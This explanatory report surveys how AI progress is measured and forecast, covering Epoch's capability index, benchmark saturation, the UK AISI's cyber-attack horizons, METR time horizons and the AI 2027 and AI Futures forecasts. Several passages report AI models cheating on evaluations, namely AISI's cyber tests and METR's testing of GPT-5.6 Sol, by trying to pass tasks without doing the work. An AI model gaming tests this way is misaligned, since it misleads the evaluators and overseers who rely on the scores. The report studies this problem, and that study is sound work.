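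The index also shows the overall trend more reliably than it ranks models with similar scores. Claude Fable 5, which set a record in June 2026, has a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8 points, a range equal to almost half a year's progress. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first in September with 166 points, two ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but Fable 5.1 led on software engineering. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median model kept it for about seven weeks. A new record is therefore weak evidence that anything unusual is happening.

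The scale has no mark for AGI, or even for human ability. Most people find the visual puzzles of the ARC-AGI benchmark easy and graduate-level science questions very hard, while the opposite has been true of many models. A forecaster can estimate when the best model will reach 180 points, but nobody knows what a model with 180 points could do.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the 2025 paper that introduced the method, proposes the more modest use of detecting the sudden acceleration that some researchers expect once AI automates AI research. This signal would be useful, but it would come only after several unusually strong models had been released.

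### How long a single benchmark lasts

Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score too high for the results to separate them. Three mathematics tests show how a harder benchmark takes over from an easier one. When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, it scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, but 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, which imitates a difficult competition for secondary-school students. No model in Epoch AI's data scored above 10% on OTIS Mock AIME until September 2024. OpenAI's o1 reached 73% in December 2024, and GPT-5 reached 91% in August 2025 but scored only 27% on FrontierMath, which has much harder problems.

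Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, lasted little longer. The best score at its July 2025 launch was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model scored 98% in September 2026, which OpenAI counts as saturation. Epoch AI had corrected faulty problems and removed some in June, so the two scores come from slightly different problem sets, but that can't account for a rise of more than 90 percentage points in 14 months.

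Scores rose faster still on ARC-AGI-3, in which a model must work out how to act in unfamiliar game-like environments. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported 0.5% for the best frontier model in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026, revised in April), 30% for Claude Opus 5 in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026), and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). These scores are comparable because the foundation ran Astra on its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. With a different harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory, Astra scored 99.9% on the same day, 37 percentage points higher.

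Scores near zero and near 100% carry little information because of the S-shaped curve. In the formula above, the expected score changes at a rate of α × p × (1 − p) for each point of capability, where p is the score as a fraction. That rate is highest at 50% and close to zero at either end. For ARC-AGI, an earlier test in the same series, Epoch AI estimates a slope (α) of 0.21. At that slope, going from 1% to 2% takes about 3.3 ECI points, or about three months at the current rate of progress. Going from 50% to 51% takes 0.2 points, or about five days. Near zero, it can therefore be hard to tell months of progress from a few lucky answers. Near 100%, the remaining questions are often faulty or unusually hard, and a much stronger model scores about the same.

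The slope also determines how long a benchmark stays useful. The expected score rises from 20% to 80% over about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. At 14 points a year, that takes about 11 months on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML, or less if progress speeds up.

Progress on ARC-AGI-3 looks less sudden when measured by the odds of success instead of the percentage. The odds rose about 86-fold between March and late July, then almost fourfold by early September, which is about one and a half doublings a month in both periods. Three results from two companies can't establish a steady trend, and the first is so close to zero that it is unreliable. Still, the underlying pace may hardly have changed, even though people watching only the percentages saw almost nothing in March and a dramatic rise by September.

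### The UK's measure of hacking ability

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) applies METR's method to a narrower and more immediately dangerous ability, finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the others. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports 80% horizons, such as 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

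In November 2025 AISI estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. The horizon would grow 2.8-fold a year at the slower rate and 5.9-fold at the faster one. Two models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then exceeded the faster trend by a wide margin. AISI wrote in May that it could not yet tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a new trend.

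A separate study by Lyptus Research, which tested models against ten security professionals, supports the general pace. It found that the models' offensive cyber capabilities had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI's February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out.

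AISI has nearly run out of tasks that are hard enough. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, and without the limit the success rates are too high to calculate a horizon.

The limit affects the trend as well as the individual horizons. Newer models make better use of a larger budget, so a low limit holds them back more than older models and makes progress look slower than it is. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a post from the summer of 2026, reports that raising the limit changes how fast the frontier appears to move. According to The Decoder, AISI's tests included newer models such as Claude Opus 4.8, and progress appeared much faster at higher budgets. AISI therefore thinks the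 doubling rate depends partly on the budget evaluators choose. In July, AISI also reported finding cheating in all its cyber evaluations, which makes high scores harder to trust.

AISI's larger simulations, called cyber ranges, are closer to a real attack, though the networks are small and undefended and the model starts with access to them. One range requires a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts, and completed a second range, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. AISI had already tested an earlier version of the same model, so abilities can also jump between the releases that appear on a chart.

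The cyber trend covers only one field, but it is easier to act on than a general one. AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British businesses, and a business can strengthen its security without knowing when AGI will arrive.

### The trends side by side

| Trend | Unit | Latest reading | Doubling time or yearly rate | Notice given | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
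| Training compute | FLOP in the final run | About 5 × 10²⁶ for the largest known run (Grok 4, July 2025) | 5× a year; doubles every 5.2 months | About two years, from data-centre construction | Leaves out experiments and doesn't reveal abilities |
| Largest data centre | H100-equivalents | 1.5 million (November 2026) | About 2.2× a year if Hyperion is on time | About two years | Doesn't show how much capacity goes to training |
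| Anthropic's compute spending | Dollars a year | Nearly $40 billion, annualised (third quarter of 2026) | 4× a year | About a year, where companies announce commitments | Can't continue at this rate for long |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Points | 166 (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | 14 points a year | Forecasts of future scores, with no score that marks AGI | Leans towards mathematics and programming |
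| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Percentage of problems solved | 98% (September 2026) | From about 5% in 14 months | About a year at most | Saturated |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Percentage score | 62.7% on the standard harness (September 2026) | From 0.5% in about six months | A few months | Depends heavily on the harness |
| AISI's cyber horizon | Expert time at 80% success | Near the limit of AISI's tasks (May 2026) | Doubled every 4.7 months until February 2026, then faster | Months | Few long tasks, and a token limit that affects the trend |

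## How is a trend turned into a date, and how have the dates held up?

Of these trends, forecasters most often use METR's time horizons to put dates on future AI. As before, the wait is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings left, which is log₂(target ÷ present value).

Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. To reach a working month, or 167 hours, the horizon would have to grow 13.9-fold, which is 3.8 doublings (log₂ 13.9). At 89 days per doubling, METR's figure for models since 2024, this would take 11 months, until January 2027. At 131 days, the figure for models since 2023, it would take 16 months, until June 2027. At 212 days, the figure in the 2025 paper, it would take 26 months, until April 2028.

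### The choice of target

A forecaster with a doubling time must still decide what length of task matters and how often the AI must succeed. The table gives the wait in months from February 2026. The rows for 80% success assume that Opus 4.6's 80% horizon is 67 minutes, about an eleventh of its 50% horizon, because that was the ratio for Claude Opus 4.5.

| Target | Doublings needed | Months at 89 days | Months at 131 days | Months at 212 days |
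|---|---|---|---|---|
| A month's work, 50% success | 3.8 | 11 | 16 | 26 |
| A month's work, 80% success | 7.2 | 21 | 31 | 50 |
| A year's work, 50% success | 7.4 | 22 | 32 | 51 |
| A year's work, 80% success | 10.8 | 32 | 46 | 75 |

In the first row, the slowest doubling time gives a date 15 months later than the fastest. At the middle doubling time, requiring 80% success instead of 50% also adds about 15 months, and so does requiring a year's work instead of a month's. The delay from requiring 80% success is uncertain, because METR's 80% horizons are less reliable than its 50% ones. If the 80% horizon were a quarter of the 50% one, the delay would be nine months.

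The projected date also depends on the present value. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, it would reach a month of work in 21 months starting from the bottom of that interval, or in six months starting from the top.

To date AGI from a trend, a forecaster has to guess what level the trend must reach. The AI Futures Project forecasts an "automated coder", AI so useful for programming that a leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. According to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), project director Daniel Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder needs from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Reaching one year instead of three takes about 1.6 fewer doublings, so at his estimate of four months per doubling,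 this judgment brought the date forward by about six months.

### Why the doublings might speed up

The formula assumes a constant doubling time. Some forecasters expect horizons to grow superexponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. One argument for this follows from the definition of AGI. A system that matches professionals at everything can do tasks of any length as well as they can, so its horizon has no upper limit. An exponential curve is finite on every date, so if AGI arrives on some date, growth has to become faster than exponential before then. Otherwise there would be a period when AI could reliably do ten-year projects but still needed four more doublings to manage 160-year ones, which is hard to picture.

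Another argument is that if AI picks up skills at a steady rate, its horizon should double faster as it gets longer. An AI that can only do tasks up to a certain length presumably lacks some skill that longer tasks require. An hour's work takes many skills that six minutes' work doesn't, but ten days' work takes few that one day's work doesn't.

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the forecast dates change little at first and then a lot. If the first doubling takes d days, n doublings take d × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 days, which approaches 10d as n grows. With d at 131 days, Opus 4.6's successors would reach a month's work in 14 months instead of 16, a year's work in 23 months instead of 32, and an unlimited horizon in 43 months, in September 2029. During the first year, this curve would be hard to tell from an ordinary exponential, and much of the warning time would have passed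 before the difference became obvious.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, the METR researcher Cotra (2026) gives a more practical reason to expect steepening. She argues that few tasks take a year in the way that fixing a bug takes an hour, because most big software projects are collections of smaller ones. AI agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks might therefore handle projects of any size, with some agents managing others. She doubts that this will fully work, since splitting a six-month project precisely enough might itself be a two-month task. One of her colleagues suggested measuring difficulty by how long a large team would take, rather than one person working alone. If he is right, horizons measured by one person's time should have started to grow superexponentially in early 2026.

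The argument from the definition shows that the curve must steepen if it is to reach AGI, but not that AGI is near. Someone who thought a one-year horizon would be enough, and then learns that AGI needs an unlimited one, should expect AGI later. The horizon may also stop being a useful measure before it becomes unlimited. Most people who attempt something that takes a successful person ten years never succeed, so an AI that managed half of such tasks might outperform human experts even though its horizon was finite.

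In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research doubted that the steepening would come soon. He argued that a plain exponential still fitted the data well. He also thought that people use the same skills on projects of a few months as on projects of several years, so the curve should steepen only around that length. He gave a 10 to 15% chance that superexponential growth would halve the average doubling time before AI could do month-long tasks at 80% success, and reported that Kokotajlo put the chance at about 35%.

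### Why they might slow down

*METR Time Horizons* suggests that horizons have grown quickly since 2024 because companies were scaling up reinforcement learning. While that training uses little of a company's computing budget, a tenfold increase adds little to the total. Once it takes up a large share, another tenfold increase means multiplying the whole budget. The paper therefore projects that doubling times will return from about 3.5 months to seven during 2026 and 2027. Two years at the faster pace would still leave horizons about ten times longer than they would otherwise have been, equal to another two years of progress at the old pace. Limits on money and chips would also slow the growth of total computing power.

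According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has sped up but that each unit of it takes more resources than the last. They conclude that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disagrees. He thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where AI improved startlingly fast by working very persistently on problems that turned out to be within its reach.

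The slowdown had not appeared in METR's series by November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, almost the same as the pace that was supposed to be temporary. However, that figure mostly reflects tasks that a program can check, and the predicted window runs to the end of 2027.

### From a curve to a forecast of AGI

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) turned trends of this kind into a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Scott Alexander defended the method in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. He pointed to Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which he thought had become a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, so he isn't a neutral judge.

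In November 2025 the group added a note explaining that 2027 had been its most likely single year and that its median dates were somewhat later. This matters for anyone who reads the title as a prediction, because when the possible dates extend far into the future, 2027 can be the most likely year even though the chance of AGI by the end of it is well under half.

The group's later AI Futures Model uses METR's series more formally. The forecasters choose the horizon that an automated coder would need, estimate how much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) an AI needs to reach it, and estimate when a company will have that much. By August 2026 they were dissatisfied with this method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, called two weaknesses "huge": nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, if any finite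 one does, and people disagree strongly about whether the trend is superexponential.

They therefore added two other methods. One uses AI companies' revenue, and the other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extrapolate uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings (log₂ 19), or 21 months, and gives May 2028.

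The target for uplift is clearer than the target for time horizons, but the present value is not. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considers too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees estimated an uplift of 4 in a survey, which is probably too high. With Kokotajlo's other two numbers unchanged, an uplift of 1.2 gives a date of spring 2029 and an uplift of 4 gives autumn 2027.

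The three methods produced similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. But this agreement is weak evidence, because the same people chose the inputs to all three methods and concede that their existing views may have biased those choices. The forecasters' ranges were also wide. Kokotajlo's 80% range for an automated coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070. Brendan Halstead's median was January 2029. All these dates assume that AI advances as fast as technically feasible, so a deliberate pause would leave the forecasts untested.

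On 5 November, METR published a report on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), and Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress since October 2025 had been about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. That would mean AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7.

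Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They consider this milestone reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also estimated a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

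| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| About January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

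The forecasters used several methods to reach the November date. A straight-line extrapolation of AI's "research taste", its judgment about which research to pursue, gave July or September 2027. An exponential extrapolation of how much employees think AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. The forecasters also ran their existing model many times and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. In half of those runs, the superhuman researcher arrived by February 2027. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, that date moved later.

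The last method deserves caution. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Keeping only the runs that match the surprise corrects the forecast if the model was sound and its inputs were wrong, but not if the model itself was wrong, because the remaining runs have the same fault. The forecasters looked for an explanation but could not reach a firm conclusion.

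Others think people changed their minds too fast. Tadepalli (2026) at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but now argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that they concern only AI research, and so have no bearing on whether AI that excels at research would soon excel at everything else, which is the main point in dispute. He also thinks more computing power for experiments probably explains some of the acceleration. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but thinks many of those who revised their dates in November should have done so months earlier.

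### How the forecasts have done

The 2025 paper allows the longest test of METR's own trend. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes in February 2025. If the horizon doubled every 212 days, the best model a year later should have had a horizon of about three hours. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, and even the bottom of its confidence interval was above the trend line. But the researchers had also noted, based on only six models, that progress might have sped up in 2024. Extrapolating from the 104-day doubling time they found for those newer models gives about ten hours.

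AI 2027 erred in the other direction, predicting progress too early. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. A commenter there said the scenario's superexponential curve reached four hours by the end of that year, and called the GPT-5 result strong evidence against it. Another observed that the scenario needed a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the month, when the best was 75%. But Naam gives an 80% horizon of four hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, only about four months later than the curve predicted.

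The gap between the curve and the models has since widened. By November 2026 the curve projected tasks that take months, while Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, estimated that the best available models could complete tasks that take 30 to 40 hours.

The scenario's writers have graded it across many measures. In April 2026 they judged that events were moving at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, and in August at 70 to 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. In November they judged that the AI-driven speed-up of research was five months ahead of the scenario. They said their largest error was about public attention to AI, which had not grown in the survey they had chosen to track.

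Within a year, Greenblatt overestimated AI progress and then underestimated it. At the start of 2025 he thought AI might reach eight-hour tasks by August. GPT-5 managed a little over two hours, and he cut his estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%. He then expected the time horizon to double every 170 days for about two years, which would have put it at about five hours in February 2026, less than half of METR's estimate for Opus 4.6. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he expected AI to speed up progress in 2026 by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3, which is at or below the bottom of METR's range for Anthropic.

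On 14 January 2026, when the record was about five hours, Cotra forecast that the best 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. By early March, when Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours, she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it. Almost all of that change comes from the doubling time. Starting from five hours in late November 2025, the horizon at the end of 2026 would be 19 hours if it doubled every 212 days, 42 hours at 131 days and 114 hours at 89 days.

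Her first forecast may still turn out closer than her second. Todd's estimate of 30 to 40 hours is within her January range and well below 100 hours. But the estimate is indirect, converted from Anthropic's internal capability index, and may use a different success rate, so it can't show which forecast is closer.

Around the same time, METR's staff answered an informal poll about the end of 2026. On average, the 12 people who answered one question gave a 68% chance that the best horizon would exceed 16 hours, and the ten who answered another gave a 29% chance that it would exceed 32 hours. In April, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at about 17 hours, passing the 16-hour mark more than eight months before the end of the year. The staff also gave only about a 60% chance that METR would have a clear figure to report. Their doubt was borne out in June, when METR (2026) found that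 its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's frequent cheating.

### How much notice the curve has given

Extending the trend has worked best for predicting the time horizon itself about a year ahead. In March 2025, someone could have estimated when AI would manage a 12-hour task by extending both of METR's trend lines from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The faster line gave March 2026 and the slower one March 2027. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026, a month before the earlier date. The trend gave almost a year's notice, which is useful, but the two dates were a year apart, and the data available in March 2025 didn't show which line to trust.

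Forecasts of what a given horizon will lead to have done much worse. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* guessed that AI would make companies' internal research about twice as fast once horizons reached roughly six months, in early 2028. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had already nearly doubled in speed. That month, Todd put the horizon at about a working week. METR's estimate may be too high, and outsiders can't check the redacted evidence. If it is even roughly right, the speedup came more than a year early, at a horizon nobody had singled out to watch.

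The errors also haven't shrunk as the predicted events came closer. Between January and August 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder about two years earlier. Between August and November, Lifland moved his date for a superhuman AI researcher about three years earlier, mainly because of an investigation inside one company, not a new point on METR's public chart.

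## Does the curve stay readable and relevant as AI improves?

METR's chart showed almost a year in advance that AI would reach 12-hour tasks. It can keep providing early warning only if METR can still place new models on it with some precision and the tasks it is based on resemble the work people worry about.

METR's time horizon estimates began to lose precision in spring 2026. METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview as "at least 16 hours", with a confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. That interval spans 2.7 doublings, or nearly ten months of progress at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months. An estimate this imprecise can't show whether the trend sped up, held steady or slowed that spring.

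### Why readings blur near the top of a task set

METR estimates a model's time horizon by finding the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. This requires tasks both shorter and longer than that length, but only five of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 take a person 16 hours or more.

If all five took 16 hours and the estimate depended only on them, then with the steepness from the earlier two-hour example (β of 1.06), a model that solved two would have a horizon of about 11 hours. Solving three would raise it to about 23 hours, and solving four to about 59. A model that solved all five would have no measurable horizon. METR's real fit also uses the shorter tasks, which makes the estimate more stable, but when a model passes nearly all of those, they provide little information about where it starts to fail.

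Repeated attempts at the same task add less information than one might expect. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) measured how often a model's attempts at a task all succeed or all fail. This happens in 83% of cases in METR's data, compared with about 60% if the attempts were independent, so the eighth attempt usually adds little to the first.

The uncertainty was growing before Mythos. In January 2026 one of the main designers of the method wrote in a note for METR that the error bars had historically spanned a factor of about two in each direction. They were wider for Claude Opus 4.5, and he had no idea whether that model's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because models tend to pass and fail the same tasks, but he saw little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the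 previous best.

Human timing data is also scarcest for the longest tasks. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), METR measured the lengths of only 96 of the suite's 162 longer tasks by timing people, and three quarters of those 96 take less than 1.3 hours. The lengths of the other 66 tasks are estimates. METR's Tom Cunningham has pointed out that errors in these estimates could have distorted the apparent acceleration of 2025, and further testing of models will not reveal them.

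### One model, three horizons

In June 2026 METR ran into another problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, before release. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same agent software. Cheating here broadly means trying to pass a task without doing the work. Sol's horizon then depended on how METR scored those attempts, and R&D World reports the three results.

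| How METR counts a cheating attempt | 50% horizon | What the choice takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, METR's standard rule | About 11.3 hours | The model could not have done the task honestly |
| Not at all | 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 | The model cheats as often on tasks it can do as on tasks it can't |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Cheating takes the same ability as doing the task |

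The middle estimate's interval extends to more than five years of full-time work because excluding the cheating attempts removed the data for several of the longest tasks. The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap of 4.6 doublings, or over 16 months of progress at the latest rate. METR did not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

The standard rule probably errs on the low side, since a model may cheat on a task it could have solved. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating probably errs on the high side, since a model has most reason to cheat when it is stuck. If newer models cheat more often than older ones, the choice of rule also changes the slope, because the standard rule lowers the latest points and leaving the attempts out raises them. AISI found cheating in all its cyber evaluations, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to METR's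 tasks.

### The price of longer tasks

METR can raise the ceiling by adding longer tasks, but timing people on them is slow and expensive. Two successful timings for each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work. According to Witkin, METR paid its testers $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses of $25 to $150 an hour, so pay alone would be $240,000 to $800,000. About four in ten attempts in the 2025 study gave no usable time. If that happened again, and the failed attempts lasted as long as the successful ones, pay could reach $1.3 million. If the work took six months, a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would more than triple in that time.

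The November 2026 update somewhat extended the range of task lengths the curve can measure, partly by using estimated lengths. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The figure is third-hand, but it agrees with Todd's estimate of 30 to 40 hours.

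Money doesn't solve everything either. Companies train their models on tasks that a program can grade, so according to the January note for METR, a benchmark graded this way will overstate the models' abilities unless its tasks are more realistic than the companies' own, which is hard to achieve.

METR has also tried a measure that doesn't need a list of timed tasks. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes this "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a human achieve the same improvement. The AI is the better buy only below that budget. METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible. Volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes since May 2024.

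METR interviewed two leading contributors to a contest to speed up training, and estimated that people need about 16 hours, worth roughly $2,500, for each further 1% speedup. It then let six models spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1% and 1.5% faster, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. This measure has no longest task for models to outgrow, and it records partial progress instead of a pass or a fail. But METR calls its estimate of the cost of human work very uncertain, and results from one contest don't yet make a trend.

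### Equal steps in time, unequal steps in difficulty

On METR's chart, a tenfold rise in task length is the same distance wherever it happens. To find out whether it is also the same amount of progress, Nguyen and Fithian re-analysed METR's results for 26 models on the 228 tasks. METR assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve, f, that can only rise or stay level:

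ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂ t).

Here α is the model's ability, while p, t and β are the success rate, human time and steepness from METR's own formula.

The fitted curve is close to straight over most of the range but almost flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task in METR's set is barely harder for AI than a two-minute one. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 therefore took much less improvement than moving from 30 minutes to five hours. This may be partly because the human times include work that has little to do with how hard a task is for a model. In METR's recordings of its testers, which Witkin quotes, people doing tasks of 5 to 15 minutes spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

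Nguyen and Fithian tested their curves on groups of tasks held out from the fit. The curves predicted success better than an improved version of METR's method on all twelve measures. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, largely from the GPT-4 era, and the two methods give nearly the same results for the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth in horizons. When they plotted each model's ability α in place of its horizon and rescaled it, the result matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (an R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect fit). METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability with a partly misleading axis label.

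The re-analysis matters more for tasks longer than a day or so, where the difficulty curve f is unknown. In the formula, one extra unit of ability lengthens the horizon by 1/(β × f′) doublings, where f′ is the steepness of f at that length. The flatter the curve, the more a given improvement lengthens the horizon. If f flattened between a week and a year, the horizon on the chart would shoot up even though the models were improving at their usual pace. Cotra's suggestion that year-long software projects are mostly collections of shorter ones implies that f does flatten.

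Gregory Lewis raised a wider doubt in an August 2026 post, *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, which Nguyen and Fithian cite. The measures in use support this doubt, since the ECI's scale is arbitrary and Nguyen and Fithian note that their difficulty scale has no natural zero or unit. The same progress is a straight line in ECI points and an exponential in hours, so whether it looks steady or explosive depends partly on the unit.

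*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to a set of mathematical programming puzzles, treats time horizons as summaries of one benchmark that depend on its human timings and mix of tasks. Lewis's objection is serious for claims about general intelligence but less serious for warnings about particular abilities. Predicting when AI will be able to carry out a given attack on a given kind of network, and checking the prediction afterwards, doesn't require a universal scale.

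### Do the tasks resemble real work?

The re-analysis assumes that METR's tasks represent real software work, which Witkin denies. Beyond the complaints already described, his strongest evidence comes from METR's own sorting of tasks by messiness. No model in the 2025 paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin thinks METR should have made that its main result. METR responds that, in the same comparison, success rose about as fast on messy tasks as on tidy ones. So messiness lowered the curve but left its slope about the same, at least for the models of that time.

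He also worries that models had seen the answers. About a third of the tasks in HCAST, which supplied most of the longer tasks, have public solutions. Of the 35 task families he could identify in METR's set, 21 consisted of tasks that were public or had public solutions. When METR later excluded the public tasks, most horizons barely changed, which resolves much of this concern. But Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, which shows how much a single recent point can depend on a few tasks.

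Witkin's more important claim is that the flaws affect the slope of the trend. Kwa and colleagues argued in 2025 that even if their measurements were wrong by a factor of ten, the trend would still lead to AI that can do tasks of days or weeks within a decade. Witkin replies that the error may differ between tasks. Specialists would probably save little time on short tasks and much more on long ones. A better sample of testers would then reduce the measured times most for the longest tasks, and the curve would rise more slowly. METR's confidence intervals don't cover this possibility.

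METR's comparison of contractors with the maintainers of its software gives a sense of the size of the effect. Suppose specialists have no advantage on a one-minute task, are 18 times faster on a 16-hour one, and have an advantage that grows smoothly in between. The 16-hour task is 960 times as long as the one-minute task, or 9.9 doublings. Measured in specialists' time, it is only 53 times as long, or 5.7 doublings, so a doubling time of 3.6 months becomes 6.2 months. If specialists are only five times faster on the long task, the doubling time becomes 4.7 months.

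The January note for METR argues that errors related to task length should matter little, because the longest tasks are about 10,000 times as long as the shortest. That holds for modest errors but is too optimistic for errors as large as 18-fold. Even so, the corrected horizon would grow almost fourfold a year, so Witkin's objection could delay the dates considerably without flattening the curve. A commenter on his article suggested he turn the criticism into predictions that METR or another group could test. The obvious test would be to time specialists on the long tasks.

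In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus grants that Mythos is far better at coding than its predecessors, but he calls a 50% success rate a low bar and points to the lack of data at 95% or 99%. A designer of the method, writing for METR, agrees that some work is worth automating only when AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, but says METR can't measure horizons at 99% reliability. It would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of lengths, almost none of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

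On METR's tasks, the 50% and 80% time horizons have doubled at almost the same rate, which suggests that requiring higher reliability shortens the horizon but barely changes how fast it grows. There is no curve for 99% reliability, so we can't check whether this holds there.

Marcus also credits much of the recent advance to tools around the models, such as code interpreters, rather than to larger models, and notes that Mythos was close to the existing trend on the broader ECI. The source of an improvement hardly matters for judging what AI can do today, but it matters for forecasting because the gain from adding a tool may come only once.

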